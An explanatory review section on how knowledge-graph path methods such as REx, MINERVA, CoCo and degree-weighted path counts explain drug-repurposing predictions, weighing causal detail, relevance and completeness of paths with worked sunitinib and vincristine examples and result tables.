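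Scientists can check a hypothesis against existing knowledge regardless of what produced it. Philosophers often separate the context of discovery (how someone arrived at an idea) from the context of justification (what supports it). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salmon considered this distinction essential. REx fits this distinction well because researchers can add a hypothesis from any source to the graph as a new triple and search for paths that support it. The search doesn't need to reproduce the reasoning of the model that made the prediction.

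Salmon also thought that plausibility belongs in justification, as part of a hypothesis's prior probability, meaning its probability before the new evidence. Suppose a good path raises the prior probability that a drug works from 2% to 10%. A laboratory test then gives a positive result for 80% of drugs that work and 10% of those that don't. After a positive result, the probability that the drug works is 47% with the path and 14% without it. After a negative result, it falls to about 2% even with the path. A path used this way helps scientists decide which candidates to test first, and a negative result can still outweigh it.

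This defence holds only if nobody presents the path as the model's reasoning. One can accurately report that the model ranks renal cancer first and that the graph also contains this path from sunitinib to the disease. Claiming that the model ranks renal cancer first because sunitinib inhibits VEGFR2 requires evidence about the model, such as a removal test. A reader who accepts that claim without evidence may trust the model's next prediction more, in the mistaken belief that the model relies on sound pharmacology.

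Even with accurate wording, the score and the path are often not independent, because the model often learns from the same graph that the path search uses. If that graph wrongly recorded that a drug inhibits VEGFR2, the error could raise the drug's score for renal cancer and also create a convincing path to the disease. A path built from sources that the model never used would be a stronger check.

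## Causal detail: does the path describe a mechanism?

Causal detail requires intermediate causes, and Nunes and colleagues say that providing them often means producing a chain of intermediaries between the drug and the disease. An intermediary only has to connect two other entities, but an intermediate cause must also respond to the entity before it and affect the one after it. A path-finding program checks only for the connection, so the intermediaries it finds may not be intermediate causes.

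### Four kinds of connection

The relations in biomedical graphs connect entities in different ways, and only some of them describe causes.

| Kind | Examples | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | inhibits, activates, causes | A change in one entity changes the other |
| Associative | associated with | The two tend to occur together, for whatever reason |
| Taxonomic | is a, is a superclass of | One entity belongs to the class that the other names |
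| Analogical | a shared side effect, a similar drug's use | The drug resembles another whose effects are known |

An analogy usually takes several links, so whether a path describes a mechanism depends on the whole path as well as the separate relations. In the side-effect path for sunitinib, sunitinib causes hypertension, sorafenib causes hypertension, and sorafenib treats renal cancer. Each statement is causal, but they don't form a causal chain, because both "causes" arrows point at hypertension and the path has to follow one of them backwards to reach sorafenib. Sunitinib has no effect on sorafenib, so the path supports the prediction only by showing that the two drugs are alike.

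The class path has one causal link, "treats", between two taxonomic ones. Nunes and colleagues call this path causal but not scientifically relevant. Even "causal" seems too strong, because the path leaves out everything that happens between taking the drug and the change in the tumour.

The protein path comes closest to a mechanism. Sunitinib inhibits VEGFR2, and angiogenesis contributes to renal cancer. Both links are causal, and both point from the drug towards the disease. The middle link, in which VEGFR2 "participates in" angiogenesis, is weaker, because a protein can participate in a process by driving it or by holding it back. A biologist knows that VEGFR2 drives angiogenesis, but the graph doesn't record this.

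### From vincristine to blood cancer

The vincristine path, which Nunes and colleagues offer as a causal mechanism, looks like this in full:

vincristine → *treats* → lymphatic cancer → *associated with* → TIA1 ← *associated with* ← blood cancer

Only the "treats" link is causal, and no link runs from vincristine to the gene TIA1. Nunes and colleagues add from the literature that TIA1 helps regulate processes such as cell death and cell growth, so the gene could well matter in cancer, but this doesn't show that vincristine acts on it. Vincristine kills dividing cells by disrupting microtubules, the fibres that pull chromosomes apart, and the path includes neither microtubules nor cell division.

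The path does support an argument from similarity. Two cancers that involve the same gene may have similar biology, so a drug for one may work against the other. The similarity is unsurprising here, because doctors generally class cancers of the lymphatic system as blood cancers.

Schatz, Melo-Filho and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Drug Discovery Hypotheses Using Knowledge Graph Patterns*, tested how convincing this kind of argument is by asking a biomedical expert on their team to rate several path types and similar patterns. In one, which had the same shape as the vincristine path, a drug treats one disease, and a gene is associated with both that disease and another. The expert rated it "reasonable in some cases". When the gene *caused* both diseases, the rating rose to "reasonable", because a shared cause is better evidence that the diseases work alike. A pattern that relied on the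 vague relation "affects" was rated only "neutral".

These are one person's ratings, but the reasoning behind them is sound. Even the best-rated pattern is still an analogy. The drug might treat the first disease by acting on something other than the shared gene, and the second disease might not involve that other target.

### Different graphs favour different paths

Nunes and colleagues found that the paths REx returns depend heavily on the graph. In Hetionet it favoured paths through side effects, and in OREGANO it favoured paths through genes. In PrimeKG, many paths consisted only of drugs, diseases and the "indication" links between them. For sunitinib, such a path might go from the drug to another disease it treats, then to a second drug for that disease, and then to renal cancer.

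Nunes and colleagues call these differences "mechanistic preferences", but side-effect paths and chains of indications are analogies. Only the gene paths could describe a mechanism, and only if their links are causal.

The contents of the graphs probably explain much of the difference. Hetionet has 138,944 links from drugs to side effects (an average of about 90 per drug) but only 11,571 from drugs to the genes whose proteins they bind (seven or eight per drug). An agent that starts from a drug therefore has many more ways to reach a disease through a side effect than through a binding link. It could explain the same hypothesis with an analogy in one graph and a possible mechanism in another, even though the biology is the same.

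### Multiplying the signs

A mechanism also has to push the disease in the right direction. One way to check is to give each causal link a sign, +1 if it increases the next thing in the chain and −1 if it decreases it. The product of the signs gives the expected effect of the whole chain:

net sign = sign of link 1 × sign of link 2 × … × sign of the last link

If the chain ends at a disease, a net sign of −1 means the drug should reduce the disease, and +1 means the drug should worsen it.

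| Chain | Signs | Net sign | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib inhibits VEGFR2, which promotes angiogenesis, which promotes renal cancer | −, +, + | − | Protective |
| Minoxidil increases VEGF, which promotes angiogenesis, which promotes renal cancer | +, +, + | + | Harmful |
| A drug inhibits a protein that suppresses a process that promotes the cancer | −, −, + | + | Harmful |
| A drug inhibits a protein associated with the cancer | −, unknown | unknown | Unknown |

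The sunitinib and minoxidil chains differ only in the sign of the first link, which reverses the conclusion. A search that ignored signs would treat the two chains as equally good explanations of a treatment. The minoxidil chain isn't evidence that the drug causes cancer, however, because it leaves out dose and the drug's other effects.

An "associated with" link has no sign, and one such link is enough to leave the net sign of the whole path unknown. Inhibiting a protein associated with a cancer would help if the protein drives the cancer, do harm if it restrains the cancer, and make no difference if it is merely a by-product.

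Most links in Hetionet lack a sign. *Explainable Drug Repurposing in Context via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Stork, Tiddi and colleagues, 2023) lists about 255,000 "upregulates" and "downregulates" links, which record whether a gene is more or less active. They make up about 11% of the graph, and most of them describe which genes are active in which parts of the body. Only about 40,000 of them connect a drug to a gene. Another 265,672 links record that one gene regulates another, but not whether it raises or lowers the other gene's activity. When a path starts with a signed link, the next link often has no sign.

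Another 15,000 or so links record that a gene is more or less active in a disease. These links have a sign, but they point from the disease to the gene, so the change in activity may be a consequence of the disease. A drug that lowers the activity of a gene the disease raises could therefore appear to reverse the disease without treating it, just as lowering a fever doesn't remove an infection.

Even a fully signed chain describes only one route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a cause with two routes to the same effect that cancel each other out. Suppose a drug directly slows a tumour's growth by 6 units. It also raises the level of a protein by 2 units, and each unit of the protein speeds up growth by 3. The total effect is:

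−6 + (2 × 3) = 0

A path through either route would describe a real mechanism, but the drug doesn't help the patient. The signs alone can't show this, because the result depends on the size of each effect. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (Hazra and Anandaram, 2026) likewise argues that a credible candidate needs evidence that it acts in the right direction at a dose patients can take.

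### The boulder and the hiker

Many philosophers doubt that causation is transitive, meaning that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks. The boulder passes overhead and the hiker survives.

Both links in this chain hold. Without the boulder, the hiker would not have ducked. With the boulder already on its way, the hiker would not have survived without ducking. Yet it sounds absurd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Comparing what happens with and without it shows why:

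| Boulder falls? | Hiker ducks? | Hiker survives? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes |

The hiker survives either way. The chain leaves out the boulder's other effect, which is to create the danger that makes ducking necessary.

Medicine has close parallels. Minoxidil widens blood vessels, which lowers blood pressure. The body reacts to the fall by releasing more renin, an enzyme that sets off a rise in blood pressure. A graph could therefore contain this path:

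minoxidil → *increases* → renin → *increases* → blood pressure

Minoxidil lowers blood pressure, but the path implies that it raises blood pressure, because both links have positive signs. Both links are nonetheless true and causal. Renin increases only in response to the drug's main effect and offsets only part of that effect.

A chain can also break because its two links concern different properties of the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes an example by Douglas Ehring, in which someone throws potassium salts into a fire. The salts turn the flame purple, and the purple flame sets fire to something nearby. But the salts didn't cause the second fire, because they changed only the flame's colour, and the flame's heat started that fire. Similarly, a protein may have two functions. If a drug blocks one and the disease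 depends on the other, a graph with a single node for the protein will still show an unbroken path. A graph can also show an unbroken path when the two links hold only in different tissues.

David Lewis, whose theory defines causes by chains of dependence, argued that causation always carries along a chain. He replied that the boulder did cause the hiker's survival in this case, and that this sounds wrong only because boulders generally endanger hikers. Drug researchers don't need to settle the dispute, because a patient needs a drug that improves the outcome, and the boulder left the hiker no better off whether or not it counts as a cause.

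### Woodward's intervention test

If a chain of true causal links isn't enough, researchers need some way to test whether a change at one end makes a difference at the other. Woodward's account of causation supplies one. Roughly, X causes Y if an intervention that changes X would also change Y in at least some circumstances. An intervention here is a precisely targeted change. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it must meet four conditions:

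- It alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
- It doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- It doesn't itself result from something that affects Y by another route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were, except any that lie between X and Y.

Moving a barometer's needle by hand meets these conditions but doesn't cause a storm, so the barometer isn't a cause. Giving patients a pill may fail the second condition, because they may recover through the placebo effect even if the drug does nothing.

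For the protein path, a researcher would want to know whether VEGFR2 affects the tumour. Giving sunitinib is a poor way to find out, because it also blocks several other receptors, and the tumour might respond to the blocking of one of those. Disabling only the VEGFR2 gene would be a cleaner test.

A further experiment could show whether sunitinib works *through* VEGFR2. The researcher would hold the receptor's activity constant, give the drug, and measure how much of the effect remained. Suppose tumours normally shrink by 40% with sunitinib but by only 10% when VEGFR2's activity can't change. Most of the effect would then depend on VEGFR2, and the rest would come from other mechanisms that the path leaves out.

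Backup systems complicate such experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a gene that produces some trait and a second gene that takes over if the first stops working. Disabling the first gene doesn't change the trait, even though that gene was producing it. A geneticist can reveal the first gene's role by keeping the backup inactive while switching the first on and off. Similarly, blocking VEGFR2 might have no effect on a tumour with a second way to grow blood vessels, even though every link in the protein path was true in the untreated tumour.

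Some evidence of this kind already exists outside the laboratory. Hazra and Anandaram describe Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited gene variants as natural interventions. If people born with a less active version of a protein develop a disease less often, the protein probably contributes to the disease. The method can fail if the variant also affects the disease by a route that bypasses the protein, because this violates Woodward's second condition.

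Hazra and Anandaram also recommend perturbation data, which record how cells change when given a drug. Evidence from both sources could help replace some "associated with" links with causal, signed ones. They conclude in their review that the paths in biomedical knowledge graphs are still associative and don't by themselves establish causes.

### Using symptoms to choose among paths

Even a promising path type can include many paths that don't describe mechanisms. Stork and colleagues discuss paths in which a drug binds to a gene's protein and the gene is associated with a disease. Diseases in Hetionet have about 94 associated genes on average. Many of these associations come from studies that compare the genomes of large groups of people, and they show only that variants of a gene are more common among people with the disease. Some of the genes contribute to the disease and others don't,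 so whether a path of this type describes a mechanism depends on the gene.

Stork and colleagues tried to pick out the better paths using a disease's symptoms (its phenotype), reasoning that a gene connected with the symptoms is more likely to be part of the underlying biology. They mined rules that connect symptoms to genes and other entities. One rule, with a confidence of 0.33, connects the gene ATP7B with ataxia telangiectasia, which Hetionet lists as a symptom. They then scored each path's coherence by adding up the confidences of all the rules that connect its entities to the disease's symptoms.

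Their system, CoCo, adds this coherence to the reward in MINERVA, the path-walking method:

reward = (1 for ending at the right type of entity) + (3 for ending at the correct entity) + 2 × coherence

A correct walk through ATP7B would earn 1 + 3 + (2 × 0.33) = 4.66 for a disease with that symptom, compared with 4 for a correct walk unconnected to the symptoms. Stork and colleagues also removed the "resembles" and "palliates" links from the graph so the agent couldn't use them as shortcuts.

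With walks of up to four links, 57% of CoCo's correct predictions had a path with some connection to the symptoms, compared with 46% of MINERVA's. The paper reports p < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05, but the gap is large relative to the variation across each system's ten runs. The two systems were about equally accurate, each with an MRR of about 0.13. CoCo's training rewarded it for these connections, so the higher percentage shows that the training worked but doesn't establish that its paths describe mechanisms better.

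Four biomedical experts gave a more independent assessment, rating the plausibility of paths on a scale from 0 to 1. CoCo's paths averaged 0.73 and MINERVA's 0.66, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the experts agreed only slightly with one another. Paths of two links scored 0.82 and paths of four links scored 0.57, so more intermediate steps did not make an explanation more believable. However, one expert found the short paths less useful because people could easily think of them unaided.

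Explanations that showed the symptom were less plausible on average (0.58) than those that didn't (0.86). The experts objected to some of the links. One pointed out that ataxia telangiectasia, an inherited disorder, is not a symptom of ovarian cancer. Two noted that a lack of oxygen before birth is a cause of epilepsy, although the graph listed it as a symptom. A method that relies on symptoms to find causes will make errors if the graph mislabels one as the other.

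### What an associative path is good for

Researchers can begin an experiment without a proven mechanism. Hazra and Anandaram treat a computed association as a first hypothesis for pharmacologists to test. An associative path can make that hypothesis more specific. For example, if a disease has 94 associated genes and a drug binds the proteins of three, those three are a sensible place to start.

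Analogical paths can also contain clues to the mechanism. Sunitinib and sorafenib both cause high blood pressure, a well-known effect of drugs that block VEGF signalling, because they share a target, VEGFR2. The side effect doesn't explain why either drug acts on the tumour, but asking why both drugs cause it would lead a researcher to that target.

This defence works better for some paths than for others. Many drugs cause nausea for unrelated reasons, so a path through nausea would give an experimenter little to investigate. The vincristine path at least suggests a definite test, which is to disable TIA1 in blood cancer cells and see whether vincristine still kills them. If it killed just as many, that would be strong evidence that the drug doesn't work through TIA1, though vincristine might still be a good treatment for blood cancer.

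## Relevance: is the path specific enough to be informative?

The class path, which runs through "antineoplastic agent" and "cancer", fails the relevance criterion even though each of its steps is true. These classes are so general that the same path would connect any cancer drug to any cancer. It gives no reason to try sunitinib on kidney tumours rather than leukaemia.

A path-finding program needs a way to measure specificity. In REx, Nunes and colleagues measure it by the number of links an entity has, hypothesizing that paths through entities with fewer links are more likely to reveal meaningful relationships.

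### Information content

Suppose we draw one triple at random from a graph. The probability that it contains the entity v is deg(v)/|G|, where deg(v), the entity's degree, is its number of links and |G| is the number of triples in the graph. Information content (IC) measures how surprising it would be to find v there:

IC(v) = −log(deg(v) / |G|)

In a graph of a million triples, a hub with 10,000 links appears in 1% of the triples, and an entity with 20 links appears in 0.002% of them. With natural logarithms, their values are:

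- Hub: −ln(0.01) ≈ 4.6
- Rare entity: −ln(0.00002) ≈ 10.8

REx scores a link by averaging the information content of its two entities, and scores a path by averaging the scores of its links. To compare two of the sunitinib paths, suppose that sunitinib and renal cancer have 500 links each, "antineoplastic agent" and "cancer" have 10,000 each, and VEGFR2 and angiogenesis have 20 each.

| Path | First link | Second link | Third link | Path average |
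|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | 6.1 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.6 |
| Protein | 9.2 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 9.7 |

Both paths start and end at the same entities, so their values differ only because of what lies between them. Nunes and colleagues evidently rescale these values, since they report that the vast majority of REx's paths score above 0.4. Dividing by the largest possible value, ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, would give the class path 0.41 and the protein path 0.71.

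### The reward and the stopping rule

REx trains an agent to walk from the drug to the disease, as MINERVA does, but it multiplies MINERVA's reward by the path's information content:

reward = (1 if the path ends at the correct disease, otherwise 0) × (average information content of the path)

A walk that ends at the wrong disease gets a reward of 0, no matter how rare the entities along it are. The protein path and the class path both end at the correct disease, and their rewards are 9.7 and 5.6. MINERVA would give each a reward of 1.

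The agent can still choose a vague route if it is more reliable. Suppose walks like the class path reach the right disease 90% of the time and walks like the protein path 50% of the time. Their average rewards are about 5.0 and 4.9, so the reward slightly favors the class path.

REx also ends a walk as soon as it reaches the object of the hypothesis. This rule replaces MINERVA's option of staying in place, which Nunes and colleagues say could produce loops and repetition. The rule depends on the correct disease, which is hidden from the agent. This is fair when a researcher supplies a hypothesis and wants a path for it. In a ranking test, however, the rule would reveal the answer by stopping any walk that reached the right disease, so the ranks are a fair measure only if the rule is limited to training.

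### Popular subjects collect more links

An entity's number of links depends partly on biology and partly on how much researchers have studied it. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* (2024) lists both natural causes and study methods among the reasons that link counts are uneven in biomedical networks such as Hetionet.

Protein interaction data are a clear example of study bias. In a common type of experiment, researchers use one protein as bait and record which others attach to it. *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements* (2015) reports a correlation above 0.5 between how often researchers had used a protein as bait and how many partners had been recorded for it. The paper also challenges an earlier finding that cancer proteins tend to have more partners than other proteins. Once study bias was taken into account, this was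 true for only some types of cancer.

Diseases with more publications also tend to have more links. In *A Network of Genes, Genetic Disorders, and Brain Areas* (2011), the correlation was 0.52 for links to brain areas and 0.36 for links to genes.

Information content also has this bias. It makes a protein look specific when few people have studied it and vague when many have. Ignoring link counts causes the opposite problem. *Node-degree aware edge sampling mitigates inflated classification performance* (2024) reports earlier findings that heavily linked entities in biomedical graphs can rank highly whatever the context. Some penalty for hubs is therefore reasonable, but it should distinguish vague hubs from those that are only well studied.

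### Clustering and counting by relation

REx corrects the plain count in two ways. First, it groups similar entities, because a graph may contain several versions of one concept. Links between these versions, such as "is a" or "synonym of", raise their counts without adding much knowledge. A version's count may also be too low because researchers recorded some of the concept's links only for another version.

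Nunes and colleagues give each entity a vector and use K-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the entities into one-tenth as many groups. They then count the links between groups. Suppose a disease appears twice in the million-triple graph, once with 200 links and once with 20, and 10 of the 20 duplicate links from the first entry. Before grouping, the values are 8.5 and 10.8, so the second entry looks much more specific. If the two entries are grouped together, they have 210 distinct links and share a value of about 8.5 (ignoring any change in the size of the graph).

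Clustering doesn't help if a whole area is neglected. If nobody has studied a protein or its close relatives, their combined count is still low.

The second correction counts only links of one relation at a time. Suppose VEGFR2 has 10,000 links, mostly to tissues and processes, but only 20 to drugs that inhibit it. Its plain information content is 4.6, the same as for "antineoplastic agent", but its information content for the relation "inhibits" is 10.8.

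Counting by relation matters because different kinds of entity have very different numbers of links. The totals that Himmelstein and colleagues published for Hetionet give the following averages:

| Kind of entity | Average number of links | Information content at that number |
|---|---|---|
| Drug class | 3 | 13.5 |
| Symptom | 8 | 12.6 |
| Side effect | 24 | 11.4 |
| Biological process | 49 | 10.7 |
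| Gene | 123 | 9.8 |

If we measure informativeness by counting all of a node's links, a typical side effect ranks as more informative than a typical gene, and a typical drug class ranks highest of all. This ranking has little to do with pharmacology, because Hetionet links side effects and drug classes only to drugs, while it links genes to tissues, processes, diseases and one another. If we count only "binds" links, a gene whose protein is a known drug target has about seven on average, so it counts as more specific than a side effect.

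The high value for drug classes is less alarming than it looks, because Himmelstein and colleagues left out kinds of drug class that merely restate what a drug treats, to avoid entries such as "antineoplastic agent". They solved the class-path problem by choosing what went into the graph, without a formula.

### Predictive results

Nunes and colleagues compared REx with MINERVA and PoLo on three graphs, averaging over five successful training runs. The table gives the MRR.

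| Method | Hetionet | PrimeKG | OREGANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.370 | 0.359 | 0.220 |
| PoLo | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.259 |
| REx | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.278 |

REx has the highest MRR on every graph, but the margins are small. On Hits@10, it ties with PoLo on Hetionet at 0.609 and trails MINERVA on PrimeKG, 0.544 to 0.546.

The standard deviation across runs was between 0.004 and 0.028, so the gap of 0.025 between REx and PoLo on Hetionet is between 1.4 and about ten times the standard error of the difference. Chance could easily explain a gap at the low end of that range, but not one at the high end.

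These results also don't show that REx predicts better than rule-based methods. Its comparison on Hetionet gives AnyBURL an MRR of 0.322, but Jiménez and colleagues obtained 0.520 on the same graph. MINERVA's results in the two studies were close, at 0.370 and 0.359.

### Removing one part at a time

Nunes and colleagues also ran ablations, which are tests that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. These are the MRR figures:

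| Version | Hetionet | PrimeKG | OREGANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REx | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.278 |
| Without the relevance reward | 0.392 | 0.376 | 0.244 |
| Without early stopping | 0.407 | 0.370 | 0.264 |
| Without either | 0.404 | 0.369 | 0.209 |

The relevance reward helps on Hetionet and OREGANO but makes little difference on PrimeKG, where Hits@10 is slightly higher without it (0.554 against 0.544). Many of REx's paths on PrimeKG consist only of drugs, diseases and indications, so they may have differed too little in relevance for the reward to matter.

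On OREGANO, removing both parts lowers performance the most, as we would expect if each part helped. On Hetionet, removing both lowers performance less than removing the relevance reward alone, but the difference is small and may be noise.

Without relevance or early stopping, REx uses the same all-or-nothing reward as MINERVA, yet it scores 0.404 on Hetionet, compared with MINERVA's 0.370. So REx has 0.034 of its total lead of 0.057 without either feature. Some of that 0.034 may come from other differences in training, such as the larger number of practice walks.

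A further test on Hetionet compared three ways of calculating information content.

| Relevance reward | MRR |
|---|---|
| None | 0.392 |
| Plain information content | 0.391 |
| Clustered | 0.370 |
| Clustered and counted by relation | 0.427 |

Plain information content, the measure in the formula, does no better than having no relevance reward, and clustering alone lowers the result. Only clustering combined with counting by relation helps. The comparison doesn't include counting by relation without clustering, so the whole gain may come from counting by relation. If so, clustering, which is meant to correct for research bias, adds nothing to accuracy, though it might still improve the explanations.

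Nunes and colleagues conclude from the ablations that information content is crucial for finding scientifically valid explanations. However, MRR measures only how highly the agent ranks the correct disease. An agent that avoids hubs may predict better because a hub leads to so many diseases that passing through it barely narrows the choice. That would be a good reason to use the reward, but it wouldn't show whether the paths are scientifically valid.

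REx's paths have higher information content than MINERVA's, and PoLo's are not far behind REx's. This confirms that the training worked, since REx's reward is information content. It would be evidence that the paths are relevant only if information content measured relevance.

### Rare but irrelevant, common but true

A path through a rare entity can still be irrelevant to the predicted link. Suppose sunitinib and another kidney cancer drug share an unusual side effect that only four other drugs cause. The path through this side effect would have high information content, but the side effect might come from an inactive ingredient in the tablets.

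The opposite error is more serious because it can hide a correct explanation. VEGFR2 and angiogenesis are both well studied. If each had 10,000 links in the earlier example instead of 20, the protein path would score 5.6, the same as the class path. Counting links by relation can correct this if few of VEGFR2's links are of the relevant type. But companies tend to develop many drugs against a target that works, so even the number of inhibitors may be high *because* the target matters.

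Specificity is still useful for choosing between similar paths. Himmelstein and colleagues looked at bupropion, an antidepressant also prescribed to help people stop smoking. One of the top paths in their model goes through terminal insomnia (waking too early), a side effect that bupropion shares with varenicline, another drug for quitting smoking. They suggest that the shared effect could indicate a common mechanism. A path through nausea would be a much weaker clue. Rarity is a reasonable guide when comparing entities of the same kind, but a poor one for comparing side effects with genes.

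Expert ratings also suggest that paths with more information content aren't always more relevant. *Agentic Personas for Adaptive Scientific Explanations with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita, 2026) reports relevance ratings by biomedical experts on a scale from 1 to 5. For drug repurposing, REx's explanations averaged 4.0, MINERVA's 2.7 and PoLo's 2.5. PoLo had the lowest rating even though its paths have more information content than MINERVA's. REx's high rating may be partly because it merges several paths and adds ontology classes, so the rating doesn't isolate the effect of the relevance reward either.

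### Degree-weighted path counts

Himmelstein and colleagues had already used a different penalty for hubs in their 2017 study. Their measure, the degree-weighted path count, first gives each path a weight:

weight of a path = d₁^(−0.4) × d₂^(−0.4) × …

Each d is the number of links of the relevant type at an entity on the path. A count of 10,000 contributes a factor of 0.025 and a count of 20 contributes 0.30, so the smaller count makes the path weigh 12 times as much. The measure then adds the weights of all paths of one type between a drug and a disease.

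The logarithm of the weight is a sum of the logarithms of the link counts, and REx's score is based on an average of the same logarithms. So the two measures rank paths of equal length between the same drug and disease in the same order if both use the same link counts.

But the two measures treat path length differently. In the million-triple graph, a path from sunitinib to renal cancer through one entity with 100 links has an average information content of 8.4. Inserting a second entity with 100 links raises the average to 8.7, so REx would reward the longer path more. Early stopping doesn't prevent this, because it only takes effect once the agent has reached the disease. Under the degree-weighted measure, every extra step with a count above 1 lowers the path's weight.

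Himmelstein and colleagues also checked whether a path type was informative beyond the effect of link counts. They shuffled Hetionet's links at random while keeping each entity's number of links of every type, and compared the results with those from the real graph. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen treatment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-treatment, where 50% is guesswork. This table shows how much better some path types did in the real graph than in the shuffled ones:

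| Path type | Gain in AUROC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The drug belongs to the same class as a drug that treats the disease | 23.3 |
| The drug chemically resembles a drug that treats the disease | 22.8 |
| The drug binds the same gene's protein as a drug that treats the disease | 21.7 |
| The drug binds the protein of a gene associated with the disease | 14.5 |
| The drug shares a side effect with a drug that treats the disease | 14.0 |
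| The drug's target shares a pathway with a gene associated with the disease | 7.6 |

The three best predictors are all analogies with existing drugs. The path types that come closest to describing a mechanism predict less well, and the one with the most biological detail predicts worst. A method that chooses paths for their predictive power will therefore tend to favour analogies. This is a strong reason not to treat a better MRR as a sign of better explanations.

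A model that has learned only which drugs and diseases are popular can also score well on known treatments. Himmelstein and colleagues estimated the probability of each treatment from how many diseases the drug treats and how many drugs treat the disease. Methotrexate, a drug for cancer and arthritis, treats 19 diseases in the graph, and 68 drugs treat hypertension. From these counts alone, they estimated a 79.6% probability that methotrexate treats hypertension. The next table compares the AUROC of these count-based estimates with that of their full model.

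| Test set | Link counts alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Known treatments in Hetionet | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Additional treatments from the database DrugCentral | 54.1% | 85.5% |
| Treatments in clinical trials | 62.5% | 70.0% |

Popularity alone predicts the known treatments as well as the full model does, but it is nearly useless for predicting the additional ones. REx's accuracy tests use recorded treatments, so a good rank in those tests could also partly reflect popularity.

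Penalising hubs doesn't reliably remove irrelevant entities either. Himmelstein and colleagues added up the contribution of each drug target to their top 100 predictions for epilepsy. GABA-A receptors, a genuine target of epilepsy drugs, came first with 15.3% of the total support. Cytochrome P450 enzymes came second with 5.6%, ahead of the sodium channel, another genuine target. These enzymes mainly affect how the body processes drugs, so they do little to explain why a drug would prevent seizures.

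Himmelstein, Zietz and colleagues (2023), in *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related*, acknowledge that the degree-weighted count is still sensitive to the number of links. A high count might mean only that both entities are popular. They therefore shuffled Hetionet 200 times and compared each count with those of shuffled pairs that had the same numbers of links. This gives a P value, the probability of a count at least as high if only popularity mattered. A path's score is then:

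path score = (the path's share of the degree-weighted count) × −log₁₀(P)

If one path makes up 30% of a count with a P value of 0.0001, its score is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, where 4 is −log₁₀(0.0001). This method adjusts for popularity more directly than clustering does, because it compares well-studied entities with equally well-studied ones, but it still measures only whether a connection is unusual.

The 2023 paper also describes MechRepoNet, a larger graph whose creators used degree-weighted counts to predict treatments and rank paths. They compared the rankings with curated mechanisms for 123 drug–disease pairs. The method generally performed well, but hundreds or thousands of paths could rank above the curated one, so a scientist reading from the top would probably stop long before reaching it.

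### Relevance judged by a language model

Jakhar and colleagues describe REx's measure as a "degree-based specificity heuristic". Their own system, TESSERA, relies on a language model's judgement instead. A language model can take into account that cytochrome P450 enzymes process many drugs, or that VEGFR2 matters in kidney cancer despite its many links. However, its judgement may be wrong, and its training text probably covers popular proteins far more than neglected ones.

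Three language models rated TESSERA's explanations for only 15 drug–disease pairs. "Contextual specificity", the closest of the five ratings to relevance, had the highest medians, from 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5. But it also changed least when Jakhar and colleagues replaced the language model's initial weights with equal ones. They attribute this to an earlier filter, which keeps only the candidates that a link-based measure places closest to the disease. Much of the specificity may therefore come from the graph's structure. The three models' ratings agreed closely, but the models can share the same mistakes.

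Nunes, Guerreiro and Pesquita added a language model to REx. They grouped written feedback from experts into two personas. Elena wants rigorous mechanisms and distrusts coincidental side effects, and Leo wants short, focused explanations. During training, the language model plays one of the personas and rates paths for validity, completeness and relevance. The average of the three ratings is the reward.

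The personas' ratings of 40 drug-repurposing explanations correlated well with the experts' ratings, at 0.74 to 0.80 for the persona Elena. This agreement is partly circular, because the personas came from the same experts' comments on the same explanations. The explanations also came from four systems of very different quality, so a persona could correlate well with the experts by recognising the better systems, without telling good paths from bad ones within a system.

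On the drug-repurposing task, the new version had an MRR of 0.438 and REx had 0.427, a difference well within ordinary variation between runs. A separate group of 22 participants rated the new version's explanations as more relevant, at 4.02 for Leo and 3.77 for Elena, compared with 3.44 for REx. However, the accompanying text was also tailored to the persona, so the paths may not fully explain the higher ratings.

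Information content still determines which paths the language model evaluates. In Nunes and colleagues' reward, a correct path with a score below 0.5 receives a fixed 0.10. A path between 0.5 and a threshold that rises during training receives 0.25, and only paths above the threshold go to the language model. This saves computation but keeps the measure's main weakness. If VEGFR2 and angiogenesis each had 10,000 links, the protein path would have a rescaled score of about 0.41. It would receive 0.10 without going to the language model, which therefore could not identify it as the mechanism.

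## Completeness and simplicity: how many paths are enough?

Sunitinib blocks several receptors besides VEGFR2, so even an accurate path through VEGFR2 covers only part of how the drug acts on a kidney tumour. Adding paths can make the explanation more complete but also less simple.

One chain is often not enough to describe the mechanisms that human curators write. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues count 32,588 nodes and 32,249 links in DrugMechDB's mechanisms for 4,583 drug–disease pairs. An unbranched chain has one more node than it has links, so if every mechanism were a single chain, the nodes would outnumber the links by at least 4,583. The difference is only 339, so branching must be common.

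An explanation could be both complete and simple if it included exactly the factors it needs, but nobody knows in advance which factors those are, so each extra path may fill a gap or add clutter. Nunes and colleagues expect that an explanation that meets the four criteria other than simplicity will very likely be larger and more complex.

Two standard measures, precision and recall, quantify the trade-off. Precision is the share of an explanation's contents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant contents that the explanation includes. Suppose a drug's mechanism involves six proteins and processes. An explanation that names three of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. One that names all six along with six irrelevant ones has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

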